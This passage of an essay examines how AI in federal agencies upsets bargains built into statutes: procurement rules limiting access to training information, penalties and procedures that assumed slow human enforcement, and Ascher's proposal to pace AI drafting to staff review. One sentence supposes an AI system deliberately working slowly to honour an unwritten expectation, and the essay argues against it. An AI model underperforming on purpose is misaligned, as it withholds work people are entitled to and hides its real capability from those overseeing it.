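Notice & Comment points out that agencies usually buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial goods, which give the government little power to demand information about how a company trained its model. An agency may therefore not know whether the model relies on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider, and it acts unlawfully if it bases a rule on such factors. The article recommends negotiated contracts instead, which are slower but could require access to training information and audit records.

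A coalition that wanted longer-lasting control could put such requirements in a statute. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send Congress automatic updates or comply automatically with court orders. This would work like a fire alarm that doesn't depend on complaints. Moe's theory suggests that opponents of a programme would also ask for logs, appeals and human approval, to slow it down. Later readers of the statute might struggle to tell who wanted which safeguard, or why.

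### When delay was part of the deal

A system can obey every word of a statute and still change the bargain behind it, because legislators expected human beings to carry it out. Rozenshtein argues that Congress often set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would pursue only the serious cases. If Congress set a fine of $10,000 when inspectors caught one violation in twenty, the expected fine was $500 per violation. A system that catches every violation raises it to $10,000 without any change to the law. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues raises the same problem for European privacy rules that regulators rarely enforce.

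The theory of structural choice extends this argument from penalties to procedures. In the earlier bargaining example, the factories could accept a river regulator 60 percent as strong as the one in the original bill, because they would lose 6 instead of the 7 they expected to lose by fighting. Suppose the concessions they won were appeals and cost studies that kept the regulator's staff busy for months, and AI now does the same work in days. If this makes the regulator 90 percent as strong as the original bill intended, the factories lose 9 and would have done better to fight.

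Faster work can also hurt the winning coalition, whose rules last partly because opponents need time and staff to repeal them. In the example about finishing rules before power changes hands, the coalition's expected loss was 0.125 if its opponents, once in office, had a 25 percent chance of reversing the rule. If AI raises that chance to 75 percent, the expected loss rises to 0.375, and the coalition would have done better with an insulated agency, where the expected loss was 0.18. ProPublica notes that a leaked DOGE presentation already proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations.

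Some delay would remain, because agencies still have to take public comments, and finishing a draft sooner does not speed up court review or animal testing. AI mainly shortens the delay caused by too few people having too much to read and write.

Replacing staff with AI could weaken other protections that Congress wrote on the assumption that people would do the work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statutory duties helped its employees fight mass layoffs. If AI could handle complaints and prepare reports, an administration could argue that it was meeting those duties with a handful of employees. The statute would not change, but the coalition would have lost the professionals it had counted on to resist political pressure.

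However, not every delay is part of a bargain. Computers also made agencies faster, and few people would say that Congress therefore needed to renegotiate every statute. There is more reason to respect a delay that someone bargained for, as the manufacturers did for the proof clause, than one caused by a backlog nobody wanted. Even then, the clause the manufacturers got required a study, not slow paperwork. An AI system that deliberately worked slowly to honour an unwritten expectation would let workers get hurt for the sake of terms that Congress never enacted.

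Rozenshtein still has a point in suggesting that bureaucratic friction may be "a feature, not a bug". Delay gives people time to sue, complain or change their minds, whether or not anyone bargained for it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open when such friction is essential to liberty and when AI can safely remove it.

One practical answer comes from Ascher, who recommends that agencies use AI only as fast as their staff can properly check its work. If a system drafts twenty rules a month and the staff can examine two, the agency should issue two. Ascher proposes this to catch errors, but it would also preserve some of the delay and professional judgment that coalitions had relied on. The approach depends on the agency keeping enough qualified staff, and cuts like those at the Agriculture Department make that harder.

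Congress could also write the obstacles it wants into new statutes, for example by setting a minimum review time or requiring a named scientist to approve each finding. Opponents who expect AI to do paperwork quickly will probably ask for limits that faster work cannot weaken, such as a cap on the number of rules or a looser pollution target. Voters can see those concessions more easily than an appeals board, so the winners may find them harder to make.

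Updating older statutes will be slow, because whichever side gains from a faster agency can block an amendment at any veto point it controls. A president who gains can also veto the amendment.
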